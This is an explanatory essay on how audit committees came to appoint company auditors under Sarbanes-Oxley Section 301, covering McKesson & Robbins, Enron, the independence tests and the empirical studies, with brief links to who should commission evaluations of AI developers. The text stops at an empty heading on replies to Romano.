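# Audit committees and auditor appointment under Sarbanes-Oxley, and who should commission evaluations of AI developers

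## How company auditors were chosen before 2002

In July 2002, after a run of large company frauds, the United States Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate accounting. Section 301 of the Act made a committee of independent board members responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the accounting firm that checks a listed company's accounts. Before then, a company's executives had usually chosen the firm that checked their own accounts. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the change made audits better. The argument also matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), which have outsiders test their models and safety practices, because somebody has to choose those evaluators, pay them and receive their findings.

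### What an audit is, and who buys it

A listed company publishes financial statements, prepared by its executives, which set out what it owns and owes, what it earned and where its cash went. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm (the outside auditor) examines the statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position. Auditors test samples of transactions rather than rechecking every one, and study the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch error and theft. They often have to judge estimates on which competent accountants can differ, such as the value of a half-built power plant.

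Shareholders, lenders and people considering buying shares rely on that opinion. The company pays for it, partly because the law leaves it little choice. Statements filed under the federal securities acts of 1933 and 1934 generally needed an independent accountant's certificate, according to a 1947 speech from the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets). Thousands of scattered investors also cannot each send in an accountant, and a single audit, bought with what is ultimately the shareholders' money, is far cheaper. But the people who sign the engagement letter for the company may be the ones whose work the auditor is about to judge.

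A company's management is the executives who run it, above all the chief executive (CEO) and the chief financial officer (CFO). Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee management, though executives often sit on the board as well. An independent director is a board member who passes legal tests for disqualifying ties to the company, though the tests do not cover every tie. An audit committee is a group of board members that oversees the company's financial reporting and its outside auditor.

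Auditor independence means freedom from pressures that would bias the auditor's judgment. Independence "in fact" means the auditor is actually free from them, and independence "in appearance" means outsiders believe so. Nobody can observe independence in fact directly, so researchers look for indirect evidence, such as going-concern opinions, restatements and earnings management. A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published warning of substantial doubt that a company can stay in business. Managers hate to receive one, so researchers often use it to measure an auditor's willingness to displease them. A restatement is a company's correction of financial statements it has published. Earnings management is the use of accounting choices to move reported profit towards a desired figure.

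### From McKesson & Robbins to the stock exchange rules

A fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), led to the first general proposal for audit committees at American companies. In December 1938 it emerged that the company had been reporting assets that did not exist, including about $19 million of the $87 million in its 1937 accounts. Its president, Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. He and three brothers, who also used false names, had invented a foreign trade in crude drugs and backed it with forged documents and dummy firms. The accounting firm Price, Waterhouse & Co. had certified the accounts.

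The SEC held hearings and published its conclusions in December 1940; they appear in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). Coster or his comptroller had appointed the auditors every year by letter. With rare exceptions, the directors took no part, and they did not know what was in the letters or in the detailed report that the auditors addressed to Coster. The Commission found that this arrangement followed generally accepted practice at the time, but concluded that the practice did not always give auditors the independence that investors needed.

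It proposed that a committee of directors who were not company officers should nominate the auditors and arrange the details of the engagement, and that stockholders should then elect the auditors at the annual meeting. It also proposed that the auditor's certificate go to the stockholders and all other reports to every member of the board. An auditor who left a job unfinished would still have to report on the work done and the reasons for stopping, and the company would have to send that report to all stockholders.

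Coster had fooled his auditors with forged documents, and the SEC found that their work on cash and customers' debts met the standards of the day. Auditors picked by a committee, working to the same standards, might also have missed the $19 million. The case for the committee rested on the more general point that an auditor who answers to public investors must also examine management's conduct.

The NYSE had already called a committee of this kind desirable "where practicable" in 1939, according to Birkett's *The Recent History of Corporate Audit Committees* (1986), but for thirty years most companies did not set one up. The accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, recommended committees in 1967, and the SEC endorsed them for all public companies in 1972. In 1974 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose whether they had one. In a survey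 that Birkett cites, 32 percent of responding companies had audit committees in 1970, and 87 percent had them in 1976.

Audit committees spread partly because directors began to see them as protection after the SEC sued three outside directors of the bankrupt Penn Central railroad, along with its former executives, in 1974. Many large companies were then found to have been bribing foreign officials. Philip Loomis, an SEC commissioner, recalled in a London speech that managers had hidden these payments from both boards and auditors, and that the SEC made new audit committees a condition of settling some of the cases (Loomis (1978), *Audit Committees*). His speech also shows how unsettled the institution still was. At the SEC's urging, the NYSE adopted a rule in January 1977 requiring every domestic company with common stock on the exchange to have an audit committee by 30 June 1978, made up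 solely of directors independent of management. The company's own board decided whether some other relationship compromised a director.

By 1978 the largest companies had to have an audit committee, but only the SEC had prescribed specific duties for these committees, Birkett notes, and only for individual companies in enforcement cases. In one such case, against a company called Killearn, the committee was to review the auditor's pay and the scope of the audit, but it would only recommend whether to keep or dismiss the auditor, and the board would decide. Two decades later, the committee's usual role was still to recommend, judging by a guide for directors on the legal site FindLaw.

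Loomis acknowledged that management had traditionally selected the auditor, sometimes with the board's formal approval. By then many companies put the appointment to a shareholder vote, as the SEC had suggested in 1940, but he considered the vote mostly symbolic because shareholders of a large company took no part in the selection. He also warned that an audit committee without a real job would be a misleading facade. The SEC had just investigated a company with such a committee, National Telephone, whose three outside directors on the audit committee had never met as a committee. The company had published optimistic forecasts while running short of cash.

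Legislators played a minor role. A 1976 Senate bill would have required audit committees, but the Senate took no action on it. Connecticut required certain corporations with at least a hundred stockholders to set them up. When Congress and the SEC pressed the accountants' institute to make having an audit committee a condition of any audit, the institute refused. Its special committee thought audit committees were helpful but not necessary for an auditor to be independent or for an audit to meet professional standards. This was the auditors' own considered view in the late 1970s, and it is a fair objection to the reformers. If professional standards and the threat of lawsuits already kept auditors honest, it mattered less who hired them.

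### Treadway and the Blue Ribbon Committee

The Treadway Commission was a private body that five accounting and finance associations sponsored to study fraudulent reporting. Its October 1987 report supported strong, independent audit committees, according to the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). In 1999 the same sponsors published a study of 200 cases of financial statement fraud. The companies tended to have boards dominated by insiders and weak audit committees that rarely met. This suggests that weak committees make fraud easier but doesn't establish it, because executives who plan to commit fraud have reason to prefer a weak committee and may have kept it weak themselves.

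By then Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, was campaigning publicly against earnings management. The magazine *CFO* reported his complaint that some audit committees met only a few times a year, skimmed the accounts and included members who were unqualified or too close to management. The NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran the Nasdaq market, responded by sponsoring an eleven-member panel of regulators, accounting officials and executives. The panel was formed in September 1998 and issued its report on 8 February 1999, according to the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees* (1999).

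The Blue Ribbon Committee made ten recommendations. It wanted every listed company to have an audit committee with a written charter and independent, "financially literate" members, at least one of them with expertise in accounting or financial management. The audit committee should assess the auditor's independence and ask the auditor about the quality of the company's accounting choices, not just whether the rules permitted them. Martin Lipton, a prominent corporate lawyer, asked whether the recommendations would confuse the roles of board, committee, management and auditor and so weaken the auditor's responsibility (Lipton (1999), in *Recommendations of the Blue Ribbon Committee*). The exchanges revised their listing rules in December 1999 anyway, and the SEC added disclosure rules.

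These were exchange and disclosure rules. Until Sarbanes-Oxley, no federal statute required a listed company to have a wholly independent audit committee (Kirkland & Ellis, 2003), and none gave such a committee the power to appoint the auditor.

### Enron's audit committee

Enron, an energy company that had become a trading house, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had moved billions of dollars of assets and debts into affiliated entities that did not appear in its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year.

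On paper, Enron's audit committee met much of what the Blue Ribbon Committee had recommended. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), for which investigators interviewed thirteen past and present directors and reviewed the board's papers. The committee had six members in 2001, and its charter required it to ensure the auditor's independence. Robert Jaedicke, its chairman for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. Another member, Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant who chaired an audit committee elsewhere. The investigators thought only one of the six had limited familiarity with complex accounting.

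Andersen did tell the committee about some of the risks in Enron's accounting. The committee met in London on 7 February 1999 for about ninety minutes, with four Andersen partners and several senior executives, including Kenneth Lay, the CEO, and Jeffrey Skilling, the president. Andersen handed out a single page listing four areas of Enron's accounting, each with at least one rating of "H", for high risk. David Duncan, who led the audit, had a fuller version that the committee did not get, on which he had written, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". A lawyer for one of Duncan's colleagues later confirmed that the partners had said as much aloud. Jaedicke remembered the meeting differently. He recalled hearing about complex transactions and careful judgments, and said that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt, even in private session, Andersen usually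 said it was comfortable.

Andersen's staff had their own reasons in 2002 to insist that they had given warning, so the exact words are open to some doubt, though the page with its column of H's is not. Nobody on the committee objected, sought a second opinion or asked for a more cautious approach, and Andersen did not propose one. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001. Jaedicke "rarely" spoke to Andersen outside meetings, and no other committee member whom the investigators interviewed had ever done so about Enron.

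Financial ties may explain some of this deference. Three of the six committee members had links that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed as compromising:

- Wakeham drew a consulting retainer of $6,000 a month from Enron on top of his director's pay.
- John Mendelsohn was president of a Texas cancer centre to which Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 in five years.
- Wendy Gramm worked at a university research centre; Enron and Lay's foundation had given the university and the centre more than $50,000.

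John Urquhart, an Enron director outside the audit committee, earned $493,914 from the company as a consultant in 2000 alone. The investigators listed no such tie for Jaedicke, who ran the committee. He received the same director's pay as the rest of the board, which Enron valued at about $350,000 in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies.

The directors said in their defence that management and Andersen had hidden the truth from them, and parts of the record support this. Andersen rated Enron a "maximum" risk client in its internal files. In February 2001 fourteen of its senior partners met to decide whether to keep the account, and kept it. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his oversight role on the Enron audit. Directors told the investigators that they had known nothing of this. Bass's removal is the strongest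 argument in the Enron record for changing who controls the auditor's appointment, because executives could influence who audited them without the knowledge of the committee charged with protecting the auditor's independence.

It is harder to argue that a committee with the power of appointment would have saved Enron. Enron's committee had direct access to the auditor and was repeatedly told about high-risk accounting, but it used neither the access nor the information. Its members liked how close Andersen was to the company, including its consulting work, which earned the firm slightly more than the audit did in 2000. If the same six people had held the sole right to hire and dismiss the auditor, they would most likely have reappointed Andersen. But they might have heard about Bass if Andersen had known that its contract depended on them and no longer on Lay's executives. When asked whether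 he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, Jaedicke told the senators, "They would not last very long if they did that." Enron is a single case, which investigators studied because it failed, so it cannot show which of these guesses is right.

The Subcommittee's report of 8 July 2002 nonetheless urged the SEC and the exchanges to require charters under which audit committees "hire and fire the outside auditor". Congress legislated without waiting for them, and President George W. Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley on 30 July. Clark (2005), in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, describes some of the major reforms of that period as taken "off the shelf", and the idea of a committee of outside directors standing between management and the auditor had been available since 1940.

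## What Section 301 transferred, and the argument for it

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit committee usually only recommended an auditor. Section 301 indirectly gave the committee the power to choose one. Congress ordered the SEC to write a rule requiring stock exchanges to set standards for the companies they list, and a company that doesn't meet those standards can lose its listing. The SEC's rule, Rule 10A-3, took effect on 25 April 2003.

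### The powers, one by one

Section 301, as codified, makes the audit committee "directly responsible for the appointment, compensation, and oversight" of the accounting firm that audits the company. The SEC's rule added "retention," which the SEC interpreted in the accompanying release to include the power to dismiss. A chief financial officer in a dispute with the auditor can complain to the committee but has no right to end the engagement.

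A company doesn't need a separate audit committee. Without one, the whole board counts as the audit committee and every director must be independent, so a company whose chief executive sits on the board can't use this option.

The committee also has final approval of all audit fees and terms. Other sections of Sarbanes-Oxley extend the committee's control to the rest of the auditor's business with the company. Congress banned auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. The committee must approve any other work in advance, including tax advice. It can approve non-audit work late if nobody recognised it as such at the start and the total is no more than 5 percent of what the company pays the auditor that year. These provisions support the power of appointment, because an auditor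 with a large consulting contract, such as Arthur Andersen had at Enron, has consulting fees to lose as well as the audit fee.

Neither Congress nor the SEC specified what overseeing the auditor's work involves. A few commenters on the draft rule asked the SEC to say which tasks stayed with management, but it declined and left each committee to decide how closely to involve itself. Under the rule's wording, a committee can comply by interviewing candidate firms and negotiating the fee, or by approving a proposal that the CFO's staff prepared.

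Oversight includes settling disagreements between management and the auditor about financial reporting. Suppose executives want to count a large sale in December and the auditor thinks it belongs in January. In the past, the auditor was often arguing with people who could replace it. Now the committee hears both sides and decides what the company will do. The committee cannot dictate the auditor's opinion, so an auditor who still disagrees can refuse to approve the accounts.

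The committee now has a legal right to hire its own lawyers, accountants and other advisers, and can use them to get a second opinion, which Enron's committee never sought. The SEC thought that a committee probably could not advise itself on every accounting or legal matter, and might need advice from people management had not engaged.

The company must pay the auditor and the advisers whatever the committee decides is appropriate. The SEC also required it to cover the committee's ordinary running costs, which Congress had not mentioned. The SEC reasoned that committees and their advisers would be less willing to take up a disagreement with management if they depended on management for money. The SEC set no limit on the spending. Most commenters had opposed one, arguing that the directors' legal duties and the rest of the board would prevent abuse.

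Section 301 also requires the committee to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees.

### Enforcement, dates and newly listed companies

An exchange enforces the rule by refusing to list the securities of a company that breaks it, or by delisting them. Delisting hurts the shareholders the rule is supposed to protect, since they lose the main market for their shares. Congress therefore required that companies get a chance to fix a defect first. Some commenters wanted a limit of 30 or 90 days, but the SEC set none and left the timetable to the exchanges.

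An exchange learns of a breach mostly from the company, which must report a material breach promptly once an executive officer becomes aware of it. The SEC considered requiring regular confirmations of compliance but decided against it, though two exchanges said they already asked for such confirmations or planned to. These arrangements can expose a committee with a disqualified member but are much less likely to expose a properly constituted committee that approves whatever the CFO proposes.

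The exchanges had until 15 July 2003 to propose their new standards, and the SEC had to approve final versions by 1 December. Most American companies then had to comply by their first annual shareholders' meeting after 15 January 2004, or by 31 October 2004 if that came sooner. Companies had asked for this timing so that shareholders could elect new directors at an ordinary meeting. Foreign companies, and small ones whose revenue and publicly held shares were each below $25 million, had until 31 July 2005. The SEC estimated that there were about 7,250 listed issuers, and nearly all of them faced the change within two years, so researchers who study its effects have few unaffected listed companies for comparison.

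Newly listed companies can phase in independent audit committees. At least one member must be independent at the time of listing, a majority within 90 days and all of them within a year. Both periods start when the company's registration statement, which it files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, becomes effective. The SEC had first proposed to exempt just one member for 90 days, and most commenters on the point thought this too strict. They pointed out that before a company goes public, its board often consists of insiders and representatives of venture capital investors, and that independent directors may hesitate to join while the share sale is uncertain. The SEC also thought that some new committees would work better if they kept members who knew the company's history.

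The phase-in relaxes only the independence requirement. For up to a year, while the company is new to public reporting, a committee with full authority over the auditor may include people whom the rule would otherwise disqualify. The company must disclose that it is using the exemption and say whether it thinks this seriously weakens the committee.

The rule has hardly changed since. The text in force in June 2026, *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), lists only two amendments, from 2005 and 2008. The committee's powers match those in the SEC's 2003 release. One visible difference is that the later deadline now refers to "smaller reporting companies" instead of "small business issuers". The U.S. Code records one later amendment to the statute's audit provisions, in 2010, which corrected the spelling of "de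 minimis" and the hyphen in "non-audit".

### What the rule leaves alone

Rule 10A-3 applies only to listed companies. It does not cover private companies or the many unlisted companies that file reports with the SEC, including those whose shares trade through quotation services such as the Pink Sheets. An AI developer with no listed securities can therefore let its executives hire and dismiss its auditor.

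Shareholders can still vote on the auditor if the company's charter or local law gives them a vote, or if the company chooses to hold one. But any recommendation the company makes to them must come from the audit committee. An instruction in the eCFR text explains that the rule concerns the division of responsibility "as between the audit committee and management". For the same reason, the rule does not override foreign laws under which a government body selects the auditor or only a court can remove it. In those cases the committee has as much of a role as local law allows, which may be purely advisory.

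The committee does not get control of the internal auditor either. Internal auditors, who are usually employees, check the company's controls and its handling of risk. The SEC asked whether the committee should appoint, pay and oversee them too. Most commenters were opposed, and the SEC did not require it. Companies on the NYSE must have an internal audit function, and the audit committee helps the board oversee that function's performance, according to the *Audit Committee Guide* (2024), a handbook for directors by the law firm Wachtell Lipton.

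Even that requirement may be loosened for new companies. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September that the Institute of Internal Auditors was asking the SEC to reject a plan giving newly listed companies up to five years to establish internal audit. The institute represents internal auditors, whose jobs are at stake, but they are also one of the committee's few sources of information besides the executives and the outside auditor. A newly listed company may also still be phasing in the committee's independent members.

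### Four powers over an examiner

When an outsider examines a company, someone has to choose the examiner, pay it, set the scope of its work and its access to the company, and receive its findings. Different people can hold these four powers, both in a financial audit and in an outside evaluation of an AI developer's models. Section 301 transfers some of them more fully than others.

| Power | What the audit committee gained | What management still holds |
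|---|---|---|
| Choosing the examiner | The right to appoint, keep or dismiss the auditor | Much of the information about the candidates |
| Paying it | The right to set the fee and draw on company funds | The routine handling of the company's money |
| Setting scope and access | The right to approve the terms of the engagement | The records, the staff and the systems |
| Receiving its findings | A direct report from the auditor | Daily contact with the auditor during its work |

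Section 301 gave the audit committee the full legal right to choose the auditor, but a committee of part-time directors knows the candidate firms less well than the finance department does. Wachtell Lipton accept that most committees will depend to some extent on the company's financial executives for information about an auditor's qualifications. They advise committees to organise the process so that the auditor understands that its client is the committee, not management.

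The same guide tells committees to compare their audit fees with those of similar companies. The comparison is meant to flag possible problems rather than to save money. A low fee can mean that the auditor is doing too little work, and a high one can mean inefficiency or raise doubts about independence. A committee that sets the fee therefore has some influence over how thorough the audit is.

The company decides only part of the audit's scope. Federal law requires every audit of this kind to include procedures for detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts, procedures for identifying significant dealings with related parties, and an evaluation of whether the company can stay in business for another year. Auditing standards add many more requirements. The committee can ask for extra work, and it approves the terms.

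Access to information changed least. Section 301 has no provision on the company's records, and the people who keep the ledgers, sign the contracts and know where the problems are still work for management. The SEC acknowledged that the audit committee "must place some reliance on management for information", and gave this as a reason for requiring complaint procedures.

### The SEC's argument and the objections to it

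The SEC was carrying out an instruction from Congress, so it did not have to prove that the transfer would work. It called the benefits hard to quantify. It also asked commenters for figures on the costs and received none, so the only total it could put on the whole exercise was $112,525, for the extra disclosure paperwork. What the release offers is an argument about incentives, which comes down to four premises:

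- Auditors favour whoever can hire and fire them.
- Independent directors' interests are closer to investors' interests than management's are.
- Independent directors are competent to choose and oversee an auditor.
- Formal authority over the auditor becomes actual control.

The SEC made the argument about hiring and firing most directly when it wrote that an auditor that regards management as its employer may lack the incentive to raise concerns and conduct an objective review. The main objection is that an accounting firm with many clients has a reputation to protect and lawsuits to fear, so it may lose more by pleasing one set of executives than it gains in fees. The accountants' institute had taken a similar view in the 1970s. Andersen also had these reasons for caution and still kept Enron as a client, so a firm's concern for its reputation does not always outweigh its interest in keeping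 a client.

The SEC also argued that appearances matter, because investors lose confidence in the accounts when the public doubts an auditor's independence, even if the audit is sound. A transfer of legal authority could restore that confidence whether or not it changed how auditors behave. Philip Loomis had this worry in 1978 about committees that were only a facade.

The SEC argued that executives face market pressure for short-term results, which can be made worse by pay that rises with the share price. It said an independent audit committee with adequate resources helps to realign the company's interests with those of its shareholders. Warren Buffett, who ran the holding company Berkshire Hathaway, disagreed in his letter to shareholders for 2002. He wrote that a director who lives largely on board fees and hopes to be invited onto other boards is very unlikely to offend a chief executive.

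Buffett's main example was the mutual fund industry. Since 1940, federal law had required at least 40 percent, and later 50 percent, of each fund's directors to be independent. Their most important tasks are to choose the firm that manages the fund's money and to negotiate its fee. Buffett wrote that they almost never considered another manager, even after years of poor results. Appointing an auditor is closely similar, since in both cases outside directors hire a firm on behalf of scattered investors. But Buffett supported his claim with observation and anecdote and gave no figures. He also had an interest in the matter, because the new rules obliged him to add independent directors to Berkshire's board. He complained that the rules might disqualify a sitting director, Ron Olson, over legal fees that made up a tiny part of Olson's income.

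The rule gives the least support to the premise about competence, because it contains no test of competence. A separate rule makes companies disclose whether they have a financial expert. "Audit committees can't audit," Buffett wrote. He had dealt with perhaps 250 directors in forty years on the boards of 19 public companies other than Berkshire, and he thought the great majority lacked business sense, interest in the job or concern for shareholders. He counted his own silences among the failures. A director can pick a reputable firm without being able to audit a company, but needs more knowledge to tell whether last year's audit was thorough or who is right in a dispute over December's sales. The power to hire advisers helps if the committee realises it needs advice.

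Buffett's most serious doubt was whether legal authority would become real control. He wrote that auditors had come to see the chief executive as their client, partly because they worked with executives every day and partly because they understood that the CEO and CFO paid them and decided whether to keep them, "no matter what the book says". He predicted, before most companies had to comply, that the new rules "won't materially change this reality". His objection depends on auditors favouring whoever controls their contract. If executives keep making the decision in practice, auditors will keep favouring them, even though the law has changed who signs.

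His own remedy was for the committee to put four questions to the auditor, record the answers and report them to shareholders:

- Would the auditor have prepared the accounts differently?
- Would an investor have received, in plain English, the information essential to understanding the company's results?
- Would the auditor, as chief executive, have used the same internal audit procedures?
- Does the auditor know of anything done to move revenue or costs from one period to another?

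Buffett thought the committee should ask at least a week before the company announced its earnings, to leave time to resolve any differences. He believed auditors would answer honestly if they knew that silence could cost them heavily in court. He considered the committee's membership much less important. Congress had already required something close to his question about different accounts. Under another section of Sarbanes-Oxley, the auditor must tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management and which one it prefers. The law requires the auditor to tell only the committee, whereas Buffett wanted shareholders to see the answer.

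## When is a committee member independent, and does it improve audits?

Section 301 gave independent directors power over the auditor, so its effect depends partly on who counts as independent. Congress set two tests for audit committee members. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. The second test, which concerns control, is that a member may not be an "affiliated person" of the company or a subsidiary.

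### The fee test and the affiliation test

The fee test rules out indirect payments to a committee member as well as a salary. Under the SEC's 2003 rule, a payment to a member's spouse counts as a payment to the member. So does a payment to a minor child or stepchild, or to an adult child or stepchild who lives in the member's home. The federal test does not count a salary paid to a sibling or to an adult child who lives elsewhere.

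Payments to a member's firm count too, if the firm sells the company accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services and the member is a partner or executive there. They count even if the member did none of the work. The SEC wanted to include partners whose own income could rise with the fees. It left out the firm's ordinary employees, as well as limited partners and other investors with no active role. It also left out lending, stockbroking and holding customer accounts, so an executive of a bank that only lends to the company can pass this test.

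There is no exception for small sums. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2000) describes the stock exchanges' more lenient 1999 rules. Nasdaq allowed up to $60,000 a year in pay for work other than board service. Both Nasdaq and the NYSE let a board appoint one member who failed the independence tests if it thought this served the company, provided the member was not a current employee or an employee's close relative. The SEC allowed neither. Companies and their advisers asked for a small-sums exception, and investor groups opposed one. The SEC pointed out that Congress had written "any" fee, and that it had included such an exception elsewhere in the Act when it wanted one. If the sum was trivial, the company could easily hire somebody else.

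A person is affiliated with a company if they control it, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. Control is the power to direct management and policies, through shares, a contract or other means. Because control depends on the facts of each case, the SEC added a safe harbour: a person who is not an executive officer and owns less than 10 percent of every class of voting shares does not count as controlling the company. A shareholder with 15 percent is not automatically disqualified, but the company has to examine whether that person has control.

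Both tests cover only current relationships. The SEC left it to the exchanges to set any "look-back" period, which would also count ties that ended recently, and most commenters agreed. The 1999 exchange rules already excluded people who had worked for the company in the previous three years, and the SEC expected the exchanges to keep such periods. The SEC also left rules on other commercial ties and more distant relatives to the exchanges.

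### Who passes

Applying the federal tests to some awkward cases gives odd results.

| Committee member | Federal tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A close friend of the chief executive | Pass | Friendship is neither a fee nor control |
| A director whom the chief executive recruited | Pass | The tests ignore how a director reached the board |
| A former finance chief on a fixed company pension | Pass | Fixed pay for past service does not count as a fee |
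| A director who lives mainly on board fees | Pass | The rule sets no limit on board pay |
| A partner in a law firm that bills the company $500 a year | Fail | Small sums count |
| A director whose spouse has a junior job at the company | Fail | A spouse's pay counts |

The pension must not depend on any further service. It can rise with the cost of living but not with the company's results. Without the exchanges' look-back rule, a finance chief could retire in June and in July join the committee overseeing the audit of accounts he had prepared.

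It was not unusual for a CEO to help choose directors. In Klein's sample of large American companies from 1992 and 1993, 52 percent either had the CEO on the committee that nominated directors or had no such committee, which left nominations to the whole board. The director Buffett describes, who lives on board fees, may have several hundred thousand dollars at stake, while the lawyer in the table has a share of $500.

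The federal tests would have disqualified Lord Wakeham from Enron's audit committee because of his consulting retainer. John Mendelsohn and Wendy Gramm, the other two members whose ties the Senate investigators thought compromising, would probably have stayed, because gifts to a cancer centre and a university are not fees for advisory services. Robert Jaedicke, the chairman, would have stayed too. The tests are easy to apply and hard to dispute, which is useful in a rule that an exchange must enforce on thousands of companies, but they miss most of what makes a person reluctant to confront a colleague.

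### Independence and earnings management

A crude definition of independence could still be useful if committees that meet it oversee better audits. The best-known test of this is Klein's study of earnings management, which exists as a 2000 draft and a 2002 article.

The method starts from accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet shown up as cash. Some accruals are an ordinary result of doing business. A growing company has more unpaid customer bills, and one with many factories has more depreciation. Klein estimated the ordinary level for each industry and year with a standard model:

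accruals / A = a(1 / A) + b(change in sales / A) + c(property, plant and equipment / A) + e

Here A is the company's total assets a year earlier, and e is whatever the model doesn't explain, known as abnormal accruals. Klein used the absolute value of e as a proxy for earnings management, since managers sometimes push profit down as well as up. Klein acknowledged that the measure is rough, because any test that uses it also tests whether the model has correctly separated ordinary accruals from abnormal ones.

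The draft covers 687 observations of companies in the S&P 500 index, excluding financial firms. Independent directors made up a majority of the audit committee in 87 percent of them and the whole committee in 43 percent. Few of the other members were executives. About one committee member in five was "affiliated", which meant a past employee, a relative of the CEO, a director with significant business ties to the company, or a director whose own company had one of the company's executives on its board. The draft's definition of independence is stricter than the federal one, which does not exclude past employees or many relatives.

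Klein found smaller abnormal accruals at companies whose committees had an independent majority. The coefficient of -0.39, on a logarithmic scale, implies that they were about a third smaller, after allowing for company size, debt, losses and several other factors. Going from a majority to full independence made no statistically detectable difference (a coefficient of 0.04). This weakens the case for Section 301's requirement of full independence, because nearly all these companies already had an independent majority.

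The majority result is somewhat fragile. In a simpler test without the other variables, Klein moved the dividing line from 50 percent to 40 and then to 60, and the relation lost statistical significance both times. A majority may matter because it wins votes, but a result that appears at only one of three cut-offs needs support from other samples. In the published version, which has the same title, Klein (2002) reported that abnormal accruals fell as committee independence rose, whereas the draft showed no such relation when it measured independence as a percentage. Neither version showed a gain specific to full independence.

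Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004) studied companies that had misstated their accounts. According to Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, a 2002 draft compared 129 of these companies, from 1991 to 1999, with 129 similar companies that had not. Misstatement or fraud was less common where the committee was fully independent. This is better evidence for the mandate than Klein's, and misstatement or fraud is more serious than abnormal accruals, many of which are within the accounting rules.

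### Going-concern opinions and dismissed auditors

Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal studied going-concern opinions at companies in financial trouble, which show more directly than abnormal accruals or restatements whether the auditor stood up to management. According to Klein, their first study, from 2000, covered 217 distressed manufacturers in 1994. Companies were less likely to receive a going-concern opinion when insiders and affiliated directors made up a larger share of the audit committee.

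*Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) examined what happened to auditors from the six largest accounting firms after they issued new going-concern opinions between 1988 and 1999. Audit committees did not yet have the powers of Section 301, but more independent ones were better at protecting the auditor from dismissal, and the link grew stronger over the period. When a company did dismiss its auditor, the independent members of the committee became significantly more likely to leave too. They may have resigned in protest or been forced out, and either would suggest that management still had more power than the committee.

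These two results fit the theory behind the Act more closely than any of the accruals findings. They suggest that auditors face a threat when they displease management and that independent directors can reduce it. *Audit Committee Independence and Disclosure* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) reports a related pattern. Distressed companies with a larger share of affiliated directors on the audit committee discussed their survival more optimistically, both in the notes to the accounts and in management's commentary.

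The committee members who protected auditors best also held less of the company's stock. But Klein found much lower abnormal accruals where an outside shareholder with at least 5 percent of the stock sat on the committee, though under 2 percent of the sample had such a member. Both findings could be true, because a large owner has good reason to want accurate accounts in ordinary years but stands to lose heavily when the auditor announces that the company may fail.

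Studies outside the United States have had mixed results. Wu, Hsu and Haslam studied British companies that later failed, which makes it easier to judge that a warning was deserved. Auditors were more likely to have given one when independent directors made up a larger share of the audit committee. Ali, in *Audit committee composition and auditor reporting*, repeated the 1994 study with Malaysian companies in 1998 and found no significant relation. Formal independence may mean something different in Malaysia, or the American result may apply less widely than it seems to.

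### Romano's case against the mandate

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2005 that Congress had required audit committees to be fully independent against the weight of the evidence. Of the sixteen studies she collected, five found that full independence helped, ten did not, and one had inconsistent results. She discounted three of the five positive studies as methodologically flawed.

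Four of the sixteen studies measured company performance, such as profits and share returns, and none found any relation. The other twelve examined the accounts, through measures such as abnormal accruals, restatements and fraud. Five of the twelve were favourable, one was inconsistent and six found no benefit.

Because Congress had required complete independence, Romano argued that the relevant comparison was between fully independent committees and those with an independent majority. If a majority did as well, the mandate limited companies' freedom to choose their committees without benefiting investors. Romano also noted that some studies had found expertise more useful than full independence, although the Act required only full independence. At the conventional significance threshold, about one test in twenty will show an effect where none exists, so a few favourable results were to be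 expected.

We can roughly check that last point. Without the three flawed studies, two of the remaining thirteen were favourable. If full independence did nothing and the studies were unrelated, two or more favourable results would occur by chance about one time in seven. The results are therefore weak evidence for the mandate, not evidence that it has no effect.

One of the two remaining studies, by Bédard and colleagues, shows how sensitive this research is to method. They examined 300 companies in 1996 and found less aggressive earnings management where the committee was fully independent, but no benefit from a mere majority, which is roughly the reverse of Klein's result. Their earlier draft had reported the opposite, as Romano recorded. They changed the statistical model and several of its variables before publication.

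The count also has weaknesses. According to Romano's summary table, most of the six unfavourable studies of accounting quality tested the percentage of independent members, and only two clearly tested full independence. One of the six, on companies accused of fraud, found no link between fraud and the percentage of independent directors, but found more fraud where there were more affiliated directors. Some samples were small. A 1996 study of fraud had only 26 pairs of companies with audit committees, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The count also leaves out Carcello and Neal's work, which bears most directly on the auditor's freedom from management.

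Romano's conclusion about the law is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Romano wanted the provision to be optional, so that companies could adopt independent committees where they found them useful. Someone can doubt that every company should be required to have such a committee and still think that many companies benefit from one.

### Replies to Romano

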